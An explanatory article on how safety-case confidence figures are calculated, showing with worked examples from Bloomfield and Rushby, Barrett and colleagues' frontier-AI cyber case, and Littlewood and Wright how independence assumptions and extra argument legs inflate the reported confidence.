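# How independence assumptions and extra argument legs inflate the calculated confidence of a safety case

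## How a safety case comes to carry a confidence figure

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An acceptably safe system may still carry some risk; *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with posing no unacceptable risk. Engineers also use the broader term "assurance case", which covers security and other properties. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the method's formal start to 1965 in the British nuclear industry and list aerospace, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that use it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks for advanced AI models.

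The older way to show that a product is safe is to follow a standard and document compliance with it. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, still works this way. It sets out 71 objectives for the most critical software and gives no explicit rationale for them. As Rushby (2015) describes in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, a safety case lets developers choose their analyses and evidence but requires them to explain why these are enough.

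The argument in a safety case is a hierarchy of claims. The top claim is the statement the case must establish. An argument step justifies the top claim from subclaims, further steps justify those subclaims from lower ones, and the lowest subclaims rest on evidence such as test records and reviews.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, work through a small example whose top claim is "the software has no unreachable code". Unreachable code, such as a debugging routine that programmers disabled but left in the product, is a hazard because a fault can make it run, with unpredictable results. The developer has tested the software and recorded the coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. Two steps lead from that record to the claim. The developer first describes the evidence, which is that the tests reached the specified coverage,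 and then interprets it: if tests written from the requirements exercise the code that thoroughly, no part of it is unreachable. The second step has a sideclaim, a statement of the conditions under which the step is valid. Here the condition is that the developer measured coverage on the executable code that runs, not on the source code that the programmers wrote.

### Passing a figure upward

To get a confidence figure, an assessor assigns a probability to each piece at the bottom of the hierarchy, then uses a rule to calculate probabilities for the claims above. Confidence in a claim is the assessor's probability that the claim is true, and doubt is one minus that, so 95% confidence leaves 5% doubt. The probability is a subjective judgement, not a frequency measured across similar programs, and preferably one that several assessors have debated and agreed on.

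In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's illustrations, a step in the argument goes from test coverage to a claim about unreachable code. The assessor is 80% confident that the tests reached the coverage and 90% confident that the sideclaim holds. Because the inference is imperfect, the assessor passes on only 95% of the confidence from below. Multiplying the three figures gives 68.4%, so one step loses nearly a third of the confidence even though none of the figures was very low. A large case has hundreds of nodes, and multiplying at every one leaves almost no confidence at the top.

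One reason to express confidence as a number is that people interpret words differently. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter, in which the people deciding on the Bay of Pigs invasion read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. A number also lets a developer compare two arguments for the same claim, or see which item of evidence the conclusion depends on most. It is also useful in industries that grade their parts by risk. Aircraft software has levels A to E, and cars have a similar scale from D down to A. A developer who wants to spend less on assuring a low-risk part needs some way to decide how much less, and a regulator could set a lower confidence threshold for that part than for the brakes.

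Bloomfield and Rushby use the Challenger disaster to show how risk estimates can mislead. Engineers had serious worries about the shuttle's O-ring seals in the cold, and managers relied on estimates that left those worries out. Partly for this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes such figures as mainly useful for less critical systems, where a developer trades effort against confidence, and for weighing the doubts that remain at the end.

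### Subclaims that a claim needs, and legs that repeat it

Suppose testing fell a little short of its coverage target, and the developer adds static analysis, in which a tool inspects the program without running it. The assessor is 95% confident from testing alone that there is no unreachable code, and 90% confident from static analysis alone. The combined confidence depends on why the developer used both methods.

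A claim that holds only if all its subclaims hold is a conjunction. In a 2025 study of safety cases for AI, Barrett and colleagues examined the claim that a dangerous AI function goes out of service within one week. This requires monitoring to detect a new cyber attack within a day, staff to revise the safety case within five days, and the system to go offline within one more day. They put their confidence in these subclaims at 48%, 81% and 56%. The claim fails if any subclaim fails, so confidence in it is the product of the three figures, about 22%. Adding another required subclaim lowers this figure unless the assessor is certain of that subclaim.

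In other arguments, each subclaim supports the same claim by a different route, called an argument leg, with its own evidence and assumptions. Each leg gives the claim another chance of being right, so we multiply the doubts. If testing leaves 5% doubt and static analysis leaves 10%, the combined doubt is 10% of 5%, or 0.5%, and confidence in the claim is 99.5%. This rule, the product of doubts, assumes that the doubts are independent.

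If the assessor had treated the same pair as a conjunction, the answer would have been 95% of 90%, or 85.5%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from how the assessor classified the step. This classification is easy to miss because the diagram shows one claim with two boxes under it either way. Bloomfield and Rushby's own earlier method multiplied confidences in every such step, so it would have given 85.5% here. They gave it up for general use because it produced a very low figure for every top claim, and that figure depended little on what the argument said, which is a fair complaint. Even in the new method, the step is still logically a conjunction, because reviewers accept the claim only once they have judged both legs sound. Only the arithmetic treats the legs as alternatives, so checking the logic doesn't tell a reviewer which arithmetic produced the figure.

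### Independence and common cause

An everyday example shows what "independent" has to mean. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2022 report retells a story by Michael Holloway of NASA, in which a teenager asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. The father wants a case that Tim is a safe driver, and he gets four subclaims: Tim has met the legal requirements, he has never had an accident, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing currently in his life is likely to make him drive worse than usual. The claim seems to need the first and last of these, while the clean record and the good reputation look more like two legs.

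Two facts are independent if learning one tells you nothing about the other. Tim's record and his reputation are not independent, since good driving produces both. This link doesn't weaken them as evidence of how well he drives. Suppose the father already knew exactly how well Tim drives. If learning the record would then tell him nothing more about the reputation, the two are conditionally independent given Tim's driving, and each adds new evidence about it.

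But suppose Tim passed his test three weeks ago and has hardly driven since. Even a terrible driver would probably have no accidents and no bad reputation after so little driving. The short history is a common cause, meaning one fault or false assumption that can make several items of evidence misleading at once. Together, the two facts should give the father closer to one fact's worth of reassurance than two. The wording of the subclaims wouldn't alert him to this, so he has to ask how long Tim has been driving.

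Testing and static analysis of software can share a gap. If the developer measured test coverage on source code, and the static analysis tool also read source code, then neither the coverage measurement nor the analysis accounts for anything the compiler added to the executable. Bloomfield and Rushby paired testing with static analysis because the two have different foundations and so "may be supposed to fail independently". That assumption may not hold in a particular project, and they put it in a sideclaim so that somebody has to defend it.

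### Inflation

Inflation is the amount by which reported confidence exceeds what the same evidence supports once the dependence within that evidence is modelled. In the extreme case, static analysis removes no concerns beyond those testing has already removed, so the evidence supports only the 95% confidence from testing alone. A reported confidence of 99.5% is then inflated by 4.5 percentage points.

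The report's confidence figure is only 4.5 percentage points too high, but it puts the doubt at 0.5% when it should be 5%, a factor of ten. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the independence assumption can cause a larger error when confidence in each leg is low. Two legs at 49% give 74% by the product of doubts, while the true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if they overlap completely, to 98%, if they do not overlap at all. This is right in percentage points, but the proportional error in the doubt is smaller for these weak legs. If they overlap completely, the rule gives a doubt of 26% when it should be 51%, a factor of about two. The proportional error seems the better guide for a safety decision, and it is largest for the strong-looking legs that a finished case would contain.

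The definition of inflation does not depend on motive. An engineer who believed the legs were independent can report the same inflated figure as one who added the second leg to raise the total. Some increases are justified, for example when a static analysis catches faults that the tests miss.

The developer's motives start to matter when a release decision depends on the confidence figure. Suppose release requires 99% confidence and testing alone gives 95%. The developer could find out what the tests missed and remove four fifths of the remaining doubt, which may take months. Or the developer could add a leg that merits only 80% confidence, and the case would pass because multiplying the two doubts, 20% and 5%, gives 1%. If the project already has a report that could serve as that leg, the developer only has to add a few boxes to a diagram.

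The sideclaim ought to guard against this by lowering the figure. With 90% confidence that the legs are diverse and independent, Bloomfield and Rushby's figure drops from 99.5% to about 89.5%. That is lower than the figure for testing alone, even though overlap between the legs would not weaken the testing. Multiplying by confidence in the sideclaim treats the claim as having no support if independence fails. So a developer who states the assumption and admits some doubt about it gets a lower figure than one who never did the static analysis, and a much lower figure than one who leaves the assumption unstated. Developers who must meet a threshold therefore have a reason not to state it.

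In 2015, Rushby described a temptation to add items to an argument "just in case". He was worried about clutter and confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support rather than objections, and not about scores. A rule that raises the total score with each added item strengthens the temptation. Evaluators are badly placed to catch such additions, because Bloomfield and Rushby describe their job as understanding the overall argument and digging into selected areas, and in general not examining every detail. Safety engineers have long used the term "paper safety" for cases that only rubber-stamp a decision, and Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases for AI could do the same.

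### How many safety cases carry a number

Probably few safety cases carry a calculated confidence figure. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases and had an average of 16 years in the field. Two had used a quantitative method on a real system. Thirteen knew of such methods but had never applied one outside toy examples. All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers, and 12 had used defeaters, which are deliberate attempts to find reasons why a claim might be false.

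Thirteen of the 19 participants held a negative view of quantitative methods and one held a positive view. Some objected that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", since managers who trust figures elsewhere in engineering will trust this one too. Others did not know how to act on a result, such as whether raising a case's score from 0.82 to 0.87 would be enough to release the system. Only six said they had used any confidence assessment, numerical or not, to support a decision to deploy. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks, and 13 of the participants were in North America, so the proportions may not hold for the whole profession. Still, if the practice were routine, it would surely have turned up more than twice. For now, inflated confidence figures are mostly a risk for those who are starting to use them in release decisions.

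Labour is part of the reason for the low uptake. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, counted an average of 370 nodes in six published cases and estimated that putting numbers on a case of about that size would take between 13 and 26 hours, depending on the method. They assumed five minutes for each item of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about an argument step, without timing anyone. They also assumed that the assessor would accept the tool's default settings in four steps out of five. One of the methods uses a Bayesian network, a graph of uncertain variables that updates probabilities on evidence. With this method, the assessor's only remaining decision at a step with default settings is whether the subclaims combine by AND or by OR. The estimate allows 30 seconds for this choice between a conjunction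 and a set of legs, which made a difference of fourteen points in the example of the unreachable code.

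## How the combination rule changes the result when the evidence stays the same

Suppose an assessor is 90%, 85% and 80% confident in the three subclaims that support a claim. Confidence in the claim can be anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, depending on the rule used to combine these figures. Bloomfield and Rushby use this example in their 2025 report to compare seven rules. With the same evidence, the doubt in the claim ranges from 45% down to 0.3%, a factor of 150.

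| Rule | Calculation | Confidence in the claim | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 | The claim needs every subclaim, and the assessor assumes nothing about dependence |
| Product of confidences | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 | The claim needs every subclaim, and the subclaims are independent |
| Conditional chain | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | The claim needs every subclaim, and each figure takes the earlier subclaims as true |
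| Average | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) ÷ 3 | 0.85 | Each subclaim deals with a separate and equal share of the risk |
| Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 | Each subclaim deals with a separate share of the risk, and the shares differ |
| Maximum | the largest of the three | 0.9 | The subclaims are legs that overlap completely |
| Product of doubts | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 | The subclaims are legs with independent doubts |

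(The printed formula for the weighted average has 0.8 and 0.85 the wrong way round, which would give 0.86. The order above gives the printed result, 0.865.)

The 90% figure has different meanings in different rows. In the sum of doubts and the product of confidences, it is confidence in a subclaim. In the maximum and the product of doubts, it is confidence in the claim itself, based on one leg of the argument. In the averages, it applies to only one share of the risk. The conditional chain needs two extra figures, 89% for the second subclaim if the first is true and 95% for the third if the first two are true. If an assessor writes "90%" next to a box without noting what it is confidence in, the choice of rule is left open, and whoever does the arithmetic later can change the result by more than 40 percentage points without changing an entry.

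### The highest and lowest possible figures

The sum of doubts and the maximum both come from the Fréchet bounds, which are the lowest and highest probabilities a combination of claims can have when the assessor assumes nothing about their dependence. The unreachable code example shows where these bounds come from. The assessor was 95% confident from testing, and 90% confident from static analysis, that the software had no unreachable code. If the software could be in any of 200 states that the assessor considers equally likely, testing rules out unreachable code in 190 of them and leaves 10 open, while static analysis leaves 20 open.

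Suppose one method misses 10 of 200 states and the other misses 20. Their combined coverage depends on how many of the missed states are the same. If all 10 are among the 20, at least one method deals with 190 states, and both deal with 180. If there is no overlap, at least one method deals with all 200, and both deal with 170. So at least one method deals with between 95% and 100% of the states, and both deal with between 85% and 90%.

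The same reasoning works for any two claims A and B, with confidences a and b. Adding a and b counts the overlap twice, so

P(A or B) = a + b − P(A and B).

The left side cannot exceed 1, so P(A and B) is at least a + b − 1, and it cannot be negative. It cannot exceed a or b either, because the overlap is part of both. Hence

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b),

and putting these limits back into the first equation gives

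max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b).

If a and b are the confidences in A and B, the sum-of-doubts rule gives the lower limit for "A and B", a + b − 1, by subtracting both doubts from 1. The lower limit for "A or B" is the larger of a and b. The product-of-doubts rule gives a value between the limits for "A or B". For example, if testing covers 95% of states, static analysis covers 90%, and the two methods are independent, then static analysis also covers 90% of the states that testing covers. The overlap is 90% of 95%, or 85.5%, so together they cover 95 + 90 − 85.5 = 99.5% of states, leaving one in 200 uncovered.

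For the three subclaims in the table, the claim's probability is between 55% and 80% if it needs all of them, and between 90% and 100% if they are legs. For any subclaims, the two ranges share at most one value, because a conjunction is at most as likely as its weakest subclaim and the figure for a set of legs is at least as high as for the strongest leg. So no assumption about dependence, however cautious, can correct for treating a requirement as a leg.

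When there is a common cause of failure, assuming independence tends to inflate confidence in argument legs and understate it for subclaims that must all hold. In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a computer that must keep its tasks apart both in time and in memory. These are logically separate subclaims, but the same operating-system kernel might enforce both. If the assessor is 90% confident in each, multiplying the two gives 81%. But if a kernel fault is the only thing that could go wrong, the subclaims hold or fail together, and confidence that both hold is 90%. For two legs at 90%, assuming independence gives 99%, and complete overlap reduces that to 90%.

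According to the 2022 report, any reasonable estimate for a set of requirements should lie between the results of the sum of doubts and the product. That looks wrong for the kernel, where the right answer is above both. The understatement of confidence also grows with each level of the argument. If every step has three subclaims and a sideclaim, and every figure at the bottom is 99%, the product gives 96% after one level, 85% after two, 52% after three and 7% after four. The sum of doubts gives zero confidence at the fourth level.

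An assessor could avoid assuming anything by reporting only the bounds, but the lower bound may be worthless for a claim with many requirements. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent with four components that must all succeed. If each succeeds 75% of the time, the lower bound on joint success is zero, which the paper calls "right and useless", and it calls the figure from assuming independence "wrong in the unsafe direction". It recommends measuring how often the components succeed together. These measurements gave a lower bound of 41%, compared with 25% from a method that used only pairs of components. A safety case for one new system will seldom have such measurements. Argument legs don't have this problem, because their lower bound is the confidence in the strongest leg, which may already be high.

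### When each subclaim covers part of the risk

Weighted averages apply when an argument divides the risk into parts. For a system with two hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby divide the argument into Hazard 1 alone, Hazard 2 alone, and everything else, including both at once. They give these parts 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and suppose that the assessor is 90%, 95% and 80% confident that the developer has dealt with them. Weighting each confidence by its share of the risk gives 90.5%. The argument also needs a sideclaim that the parts cover all the risk without overlapping. Multiplying by 99% confidence in that sideclaim gives 89.6%.

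Averaging is sound when exactly one of the circumstances will occur, such as one set of operating conditions on a given flight. The average is then the chance that the developer has dealt with whichever one occurs. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest the rule for an argument divided over the components of a larger system, where it seems much less safe. A system runs all its components at once. If a fault in any of them would make the system unsafe, the claim is true only if every subclaim is true, and the same three figures give a product of 68.4% instead of an average of 90.5%.

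### How sure the assessor must be that legs are independent

With 90% confidence in the independence sideclaim, the combined confidence from testing and static analysis was about 89.5%, lower than from testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from this only that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low.

We can calculate how much confidence in independence the second leg needs before it helps. If s is confidence in the sideclaim, the two legs beat testing alone when

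s × 0.995 > 0.95,

which means that s must exceed about 95.5%. For legs with confidences a and b, where a is the larger, the condition is

s > a ÷ (1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)).

The divisor is never more than 1, so s must be at least as high as confidence in the stronger leg. If testing alone gave 99% confidence and static analysis alone gave 90%, the assessor would have to be 99.1% sure the two were independent before adding static analysis helped. It is hard to imagine evidence that could make anyone that sure about two ways of checking software, so under this rule a second leg will seldom help a case that is already strong.

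Multiplying by the sideclaim makes sense for some conditions. If the developer measured test coverage on source code rather than on the executable, it's reasonable to treat the step from coverage to the claim as worthless. Independence is different because the assessor still has the 95% from testing even if the two legs overlap completely.

A less severe calculation keeps that support. With 90% probability the legs are independent and the figure is 99.5%. With 10% probability they overlap and the figure is 95%. Together,

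0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.9905.

The doubt is 0.95%, nearly twice the 0.5% from assuming independence outright but far below the 10.45% from multiplying the confidences. Bloomfield and Rushby use a formula of this form for overall risk near the end of their report. It weights the risk if the assurance argument is right by the confidence in that argument, weights the risk if the argument is wrong by the doubt, and adds the two. They don't apply the formula to the independence sideclaim, though it seems to give the better estimate there.

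The calculation can still overstate confidence because it assumes that testing keeps its full 95% when independence fails. A flaw shared by both legs may also weaken the testing. Suppose testing justifies 95% confidence if the legs share no flaw, but discovering a shared flaw would cut that to 80%, with static analysis adding nothing. With a 10% chance of such a flaw, the two legs together give 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 80% = 97.55%, while testing alone gives 93.5%. Adding the second leg still raises confidence, but the remaining doubt is 2.45%, about five times the 0.5% calculated by assuming independence. For modelling such links, Bloomfield and Rushby refer readers to a Bayesian network by Littlewood and Wright, which combines testing with formal verification.

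The milder formula has no break-even point, so even with only 10% confidence in independence, adding static analysis would raise the figure from 95% to 95.45%. This gives developers a reason to add legs that contribute very little, while multiplication gives them a reason to hide doubts about independence. I don't expect any formula to remove both incentives. When assessors don't know how their legs are related, Bloomfield and Rushby advise them to try different assumptions and investigate further if the result changes much. A reviewer can use the bounds in the same way.

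### A chain of deadlines presented as three legs

The example of taking a dangerous AI system offline within a week comes from Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They applied Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging safety cases, to a published template for arguing that an AI model lacks the ability to cause serious cyber harm. The template covers known kinds of attack by testing the model. Because nobody can test for an attack they haven't thought of, the argument also relies on detecting new kinds of attack after release and shutting the model down in time. It includes a sideclaim that detection, revision of the safety case and shutdown follow one another without delay, because gaps between them could push the total past a week even if each step met its deadline.

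Each of the confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% is the product of confidence in a subclaim given its evidence and confidence in a sideclaim about that evidence. Barrett and colleagues used hypothetical values of 60% and 80% for detection, 90% and 90% for revision, and 80% and 70% for going offline. Their final figure was 17%, because they also included 80% confidence in the sideclaim about delays. Bloomfield and Rushby repeated the calculation without that sideclaim and got 22%. Under the sum of doubts, the result falls below zero, which counts as no confidence.

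To reach 95% for this fragment, an assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven inputs. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult because so much depends on what people will do under pressure. They also tested getting such inputs from a panel of 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini model, which played experts in different fields and revised their forecasts after seeing a summary of the others' answers. On 100 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, they found the panel better calibrated than the site's own forecasts. The panel's answers about weaknesses in the cyber argument varied by only a few points across ten runs. This consistency is useful for reproducibility, but copies of one model share their training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 experts.

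Barrett and colleagues warned that the low results were specific to one structure, in which the claim needs every subclaim and the subclaims are independent. They suggested that confidence might improve where "multiple diverse sub-arguments" could support a single claim. This is reasonable advice, but an analyst could apply it without adding any evidence, by relabelling the same three subclaims as independent legs and multiplying their doubts. The doubts are 52%, 19% and 44%, and their product is about 4.3%. Confidence in the seven-day claim therefore rises from 22% to about 96%, with the same monitoring and staff.

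The label is false because none of the three subclaims could support the claim by itself. If monitoring takes a month to detect the attack, it doesn't help that staff could switch the system off within an hour of being told. The figures don't fit the label either, since the 48% is confidence that monitoring will detect the attack within a day, not that the system will be offline within a week. A leg's figure has to be confidence in the claim above it. With testing and static analysis, both figures were confidence that there was no unreachable code.

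Diversity might really help in one part of the chain that Barrett and colleagues describe. The developer could watch for new attacks both by analysing chat groups on the dark web and by sharing intelligence with companies' security centres. Either source might be enough to detect an attack, and the gain depends on how often one reveals an attack that the other misses. If each source deserves 48% confidence and they fail independently, confidence in detection rises to 73%, and confidence in the whole chain rises from 22% to 33%. This improvement is real but much smaller than the one relabelling produces, because the developer still has to revise the safety case and take the system offline.

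The 22% may be too low or too high. Bloomfield and Rushby call the product exact for this example because the later subclaims are worded as if the earlier steps were already done. For instance, staff have five days from detection. But the product is exact only if whoever supplied the 81% and 56% also assumed the earlier steps were done. Barrett and colleagues point out that the three activities may share a budget, a team and the same information, and that faster revision would leave more time for the shutdown. An attack that took two days to detect and three to address in the safety case would miss the first deadline but could still meet the seven-day limit, yet it is still a failure under the product rule. Allowing for this means estimating the total time, which might give a figure higher than 22%, but the estimate would have to keep the three activities in sequence.

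### Logical soundness comes first

Bloomfield and Rushby's answer to cases like this one is that Assurance 2.0 gives an argument a confidence figure only after it has passed a logical review and a search for defeaters. No reviewer would accept a subclaim at 48% as true, so the fragment would go back to the developer before anyone considered the arithmetic. They reply similarly to Graydon and Holloway, who had shown that twelve earlier methods could produce implausible figures. In the abstract to the March 2026 revision, Bloomfield and Rushby still give logical soundness and the search for defeaters as the main criteria and recommend the calculation as "an additional tool".

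This works well when subclaims are obviously weak, but it helps less when they all look strong. If detection, revision and shutdown were each raised to 95%, reviewers might well accept all three. The correct figure would then be about 86%, but the product of doubts would give 99.99%. A careful reviewer should still object to a sideclaim that calls these steps independent legs, if the developer has written one. It is harder to catch a flaw shared by two genuine legs, such as testing and static analysis, when neither reveals it. Both legs can pass a logical review, which does not measure their overlap.

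How much an inflated figure matters also depends on how people use it. Bloomfield and Rushby advised caution in 2022 about the absolute numbers, since different assessors may judge the same evidence very differently, and said the final decision should be a broad human judgement. But in the uses they recommend, such as comparing two arguments, multiplying the doubts favours the argument with more legs.

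The 2022 report also describes how the figure affects the amount of testing a system needs. The chance that a system fails when called on is the doubt about whether it has a dangerous fault, multiplied by the chance that such a fault would cause a failure then. Early nuclear protection systems got no credit for assurance, so their developers had to test enough to show less than one failure in 1,000 demands. If regulators had accepted 90% confidence that there was no fault, testing to one in 100 would have met the same target. Because the calculation multiplies by the doubt, a developer who reports 0.5% doubt when the evidence supports 5% will predict a failure rate ten times too low.

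## What a second argument leg adds when the legs share assumptions

Nuclear engineers often protect a reactor with two safety channels of different design, so that if one fails to shut it down, the other may still do so. A safety case with two argument legs applies the same idea to reasoning. The case for Britain's Sizewell B power station used two legs to support a claim about its protection software. One relied on the quality of the development process, and the other on direct examination of the finished software.

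Engineers already had probability models for diverse channels, but apparently none for diverse arguments. Bloomfield and Littlewood began to adapt those models to arguments in *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003). In 2004 they presented a later version, *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, at a conference on nuclear instrumentation.

### Doubt that more testing cannot remove

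The model separates doubt about a leg's evidence from doubt about its assumptions. Suppose a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without failing. If the tests represent real demands, and the demands are independent of each other, this supports 99% confidence that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Write α for the doubt that remains when the assumptions are true, here 1%, and p for the doubt about the assumptions themselves. If we treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are false, the doubt from this leg is at most

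α(1 − p) + p.

When α and p are both 1%, the doubt is about 2%, twice the doubt from the test result alone. More tests make α smaller, but they can't bring the doubt below p. A second leg with different assumptions might, depending on r, the probability that both sets of assumptions are false.

Bloomfield and Littlewood work through two testing legs with α and p both at 10%, so that each leg alone gives 81% confidence. Suppose, cautiously, that two sound legs justify no more confidence than one. With both legs the doubt is then at most

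α(1 − r) + r.

If the two sets of assumptions always fail together, r is 10% and confidence stays at 81%. Confidence rises to 85.5% when r is 5%, and to 89.1% when r is 1%, its value if they fail independently. Confidence can't exceed 90% even if the assumptions never fail together, because the test evidence still leaves 10% doubt.

Multiplying the doubts for the same two legs gives a confidence of 96.4%. This exceeds the 90% ceiling because it treats both the assumptions and the doubts left by the two sets of tests as independent. Bloomfield and Littlewood get an even higher figure, 97.2%, by supposing that the claim is certain if both legs are sound, which they call "perhaps unrealistically optimistic". In this small model, two legs at 81% can therefore give a combined confidence anywhere from 81% to 97.2%.

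In another of their examples, one leg is testing, again giving 81% confidence, and the other is a mathematical proof that the software has no faults. The proof makes the claim certain if its assumptions hold, and the assessor is 90% sure that they do. With independent assumptions, the two legs give 98.1%, exactly the figure obtained by multiplying their doubts. Their formula gives less confidence when the assumptions overlap. If r is 5% instead of 1%, confidence is 94.5%. If the testing assumptions are false whenever the proof's assumptions are, the testing adds nothing and confidence is 90%, the same as for the proof alone.

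Bloomfield and Littlewood think it is unreasonable to assume independence here, for a reason they take from models of diverse software. If engineers discover that their tests did not resemble real use, this suggests that they "do not understand things well" in general, so the specification behind the proof becomes doubtful too. An engineer who knows the weak points of one leg could perhaps design another to avoid them, and the two would then fail together less often than independent legs. But each leg would have to rest on weaker assumptions, so it would probably need more evidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood also mention a study of physics in which many separate groups measured constants such as the speed of light for over a century and were overconfident about their accuracy.

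The model keeps p fixed when the evidence comes in. This is a limitation because a long run of tests without failure could mean that the system is very reliable or that whoever judges the results cannot recognise a failure.

### A testing leg, a verification leg and what connects them

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a Bayesian network that allows for both explanations. The claim is again that a protection system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The testing leg relies on an oracle, the person or program that judges whether each test result is right. The verification leg relies on a specification, because verification means proving that the program meets it. If the engineers misunderstood what the system should do, they may have built the same misunderstanding into the specification and the oracle.

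The network has six variables:

| Variable | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| S | The system's true probability of failure on a demand |
| Z | Whether the specification is correct |
| O | Whether the oracle is correct |
| V | Whether the system passes verification against the specification |
| T | Whether the tests show any failures |
| C | Whether the assessor accepts the claim |

An assessor can observe V and T but has only beliefs about S, Z and O. Littlewood and Wright focus on the best outcome, in which the system passes verification and shows no failures in testing. The assessor then accepts the claim, and the doubt is the probability that S is still above one in 1,000.

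The specification affects the system, the verification result and the oracle. The model assumes that, once the assessor knows whether the specification is correct, learning about the oracle gives no further information about the system or the verification. The test results depend only on the system and the oracle.

Littlewood and Wright then make two assumptions, which they call conservative: that any system passes verification against an incorrect specification, and that an incorrect oracle never reports a failure. A leg whose underlying assumption is false therefore always produces favourable evidence.

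The legs are more reliable when their assumptions hold. If the oracle is correct, a system that fails on each demand with probability s passes n tests with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. For s = 0.001, the chance of passing 4,602 tests is about 1%. Even with a correct specification, verification can reject a perfect system or pass an imperfect one, and the model assigns each error its own probability.

### One thousand imaginary systems

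In their first example, the assessor is 80% confident in the specification, 80% confident in the oracle, and believes there is a 10% chance that both are wrong. So the oracle has a 50% chance of being wrong if the specification is wrong, but only a 12.5% chance if the specification is correct.

The assessor gives the system a 50% chance of being perfect if the specification is correct, and 20% if it isn't. Imperfect systems fail on one demand in 1,000 on average, although many are better or worse than that. Verification against a correct specification rejects 10% of perfect systems and passes 10% of imperfect ones. There are 4,602 tests.

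The counts below are for 1,000 imaginary systems that match these beliefs, calculated from the published parameters. Dividing the unsafe systems by the total in each row gives the same doubts that Littlewood and Wright report for one leg and for both.

| Systems | Unsafe (miss the target) | Safe (meet the target) | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 206 | 794 | 0.206 |
| Pass verification | 74 | 526 | 0.12 |
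| Pass testing | 48 | 599 | 0.074 |
| Pass both | 31 | 474 | 0.062 |

Of the 206 unsafe systems, 59 have an incorrect specification and 147 have a correct one. All 59 pass verification, and so do about 15 of the 147. Half of the 59 also have an incorrect oracle, so about 29 of them pass the tests. Only about two of the 15 have an incorrect oracle and pass the tests. In total, about 31 unsafe systems pass both verification and testing, and about 29 of them have both an incorrect specification and an incorrect oracle.

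Adding verification to testing reduces the doubt by about a sixth, from 0.074 to 0.062. Multiplying the two doubts instead gives 0.0091, a reduction of nearly nine tenths. This puts confidence at 99.1%, which is 5.3 percentage points above the model's 93.8%, and understates the doubt by a factor of nearly seven.

The benefit is even smaller when the assessor trusts the specification and the oracle less. With 60% confidence in each instead of 80%, and the same covariance between them, Littlewood and Wright calculate a doubt of 0.14 from testing alone and 0.12 from both legs. With 40% confidence in each, the second leg reduces the doubt only from 0.20 to 0.19.

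### Counting the starting belief twice

Shared assumptions explain only part of the gap between 0.0091 and 0.062. The other part comes from counting the assessor's prior, the confidence held before reading any evidence, again with each report. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident in a claim and then reads two reports that contain no information. Confidence given either report is still 80%, but multiplying the doubts, 20% by 20%, gives 4%, so the calculated confidence rises to 96%. A third empty report would raise it to 99.2%.

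Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out which rule suits which kind of number. The rule behind the product of doubts suits finding the probability that at least one of two independent events will happen, such as at least one of two independent alarms ringing. But 92.6% confidence after testing is the probability that the claim is true, given a clean test record and everything the assessor believed before, rather than the chance that testing "works".

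For two probabilities of that kind, Tammet and colleagues give a different rule. It uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. If both legs start from the same prior, then

odds from both legs = (odds from leg 1 × odds from leg 2) ÷ prior odds.

Without the division, the calculation "counts the prior twice". With it, the rule correctly returns 80% for the two empty reports, because the odds are 4 each time and 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4. The rule also requires the two pieces of evidence to be conditionally independent, both when the claim is true and when it is false.

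The same rule works with odds against the claim. In Littlewood and Wright's example, those odds are 206 to 794 before any evidence, 74 to 526 after verification and 48 to 599 after testing. Combining them gives a doubt of about 0.042, more than four times the product of doubts. The calculation still leaves out any assumptions the legs share.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. Verification leaves about 60% of the original doubt and testing leaves about 36%. Together they would leave 21% of it, and 21% of 0.206 is 0.044. Multiplying is reasonable here because the figures are the shares of doubt that each leg leaves, but multiplying the doubts themselves would give the wrong answer.

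This matters for Bloomfield and Rushby's method because they take confidence from an item of evidence to be the probability of the claim given that evidence, a probability that includes the prior. In the unreachable code example, with legs at 95% and 90%, an assessor who was 80% confident before seeing either should end at 97.7% by the odds rule, not 99.5%, even if the two methods share no flaw.

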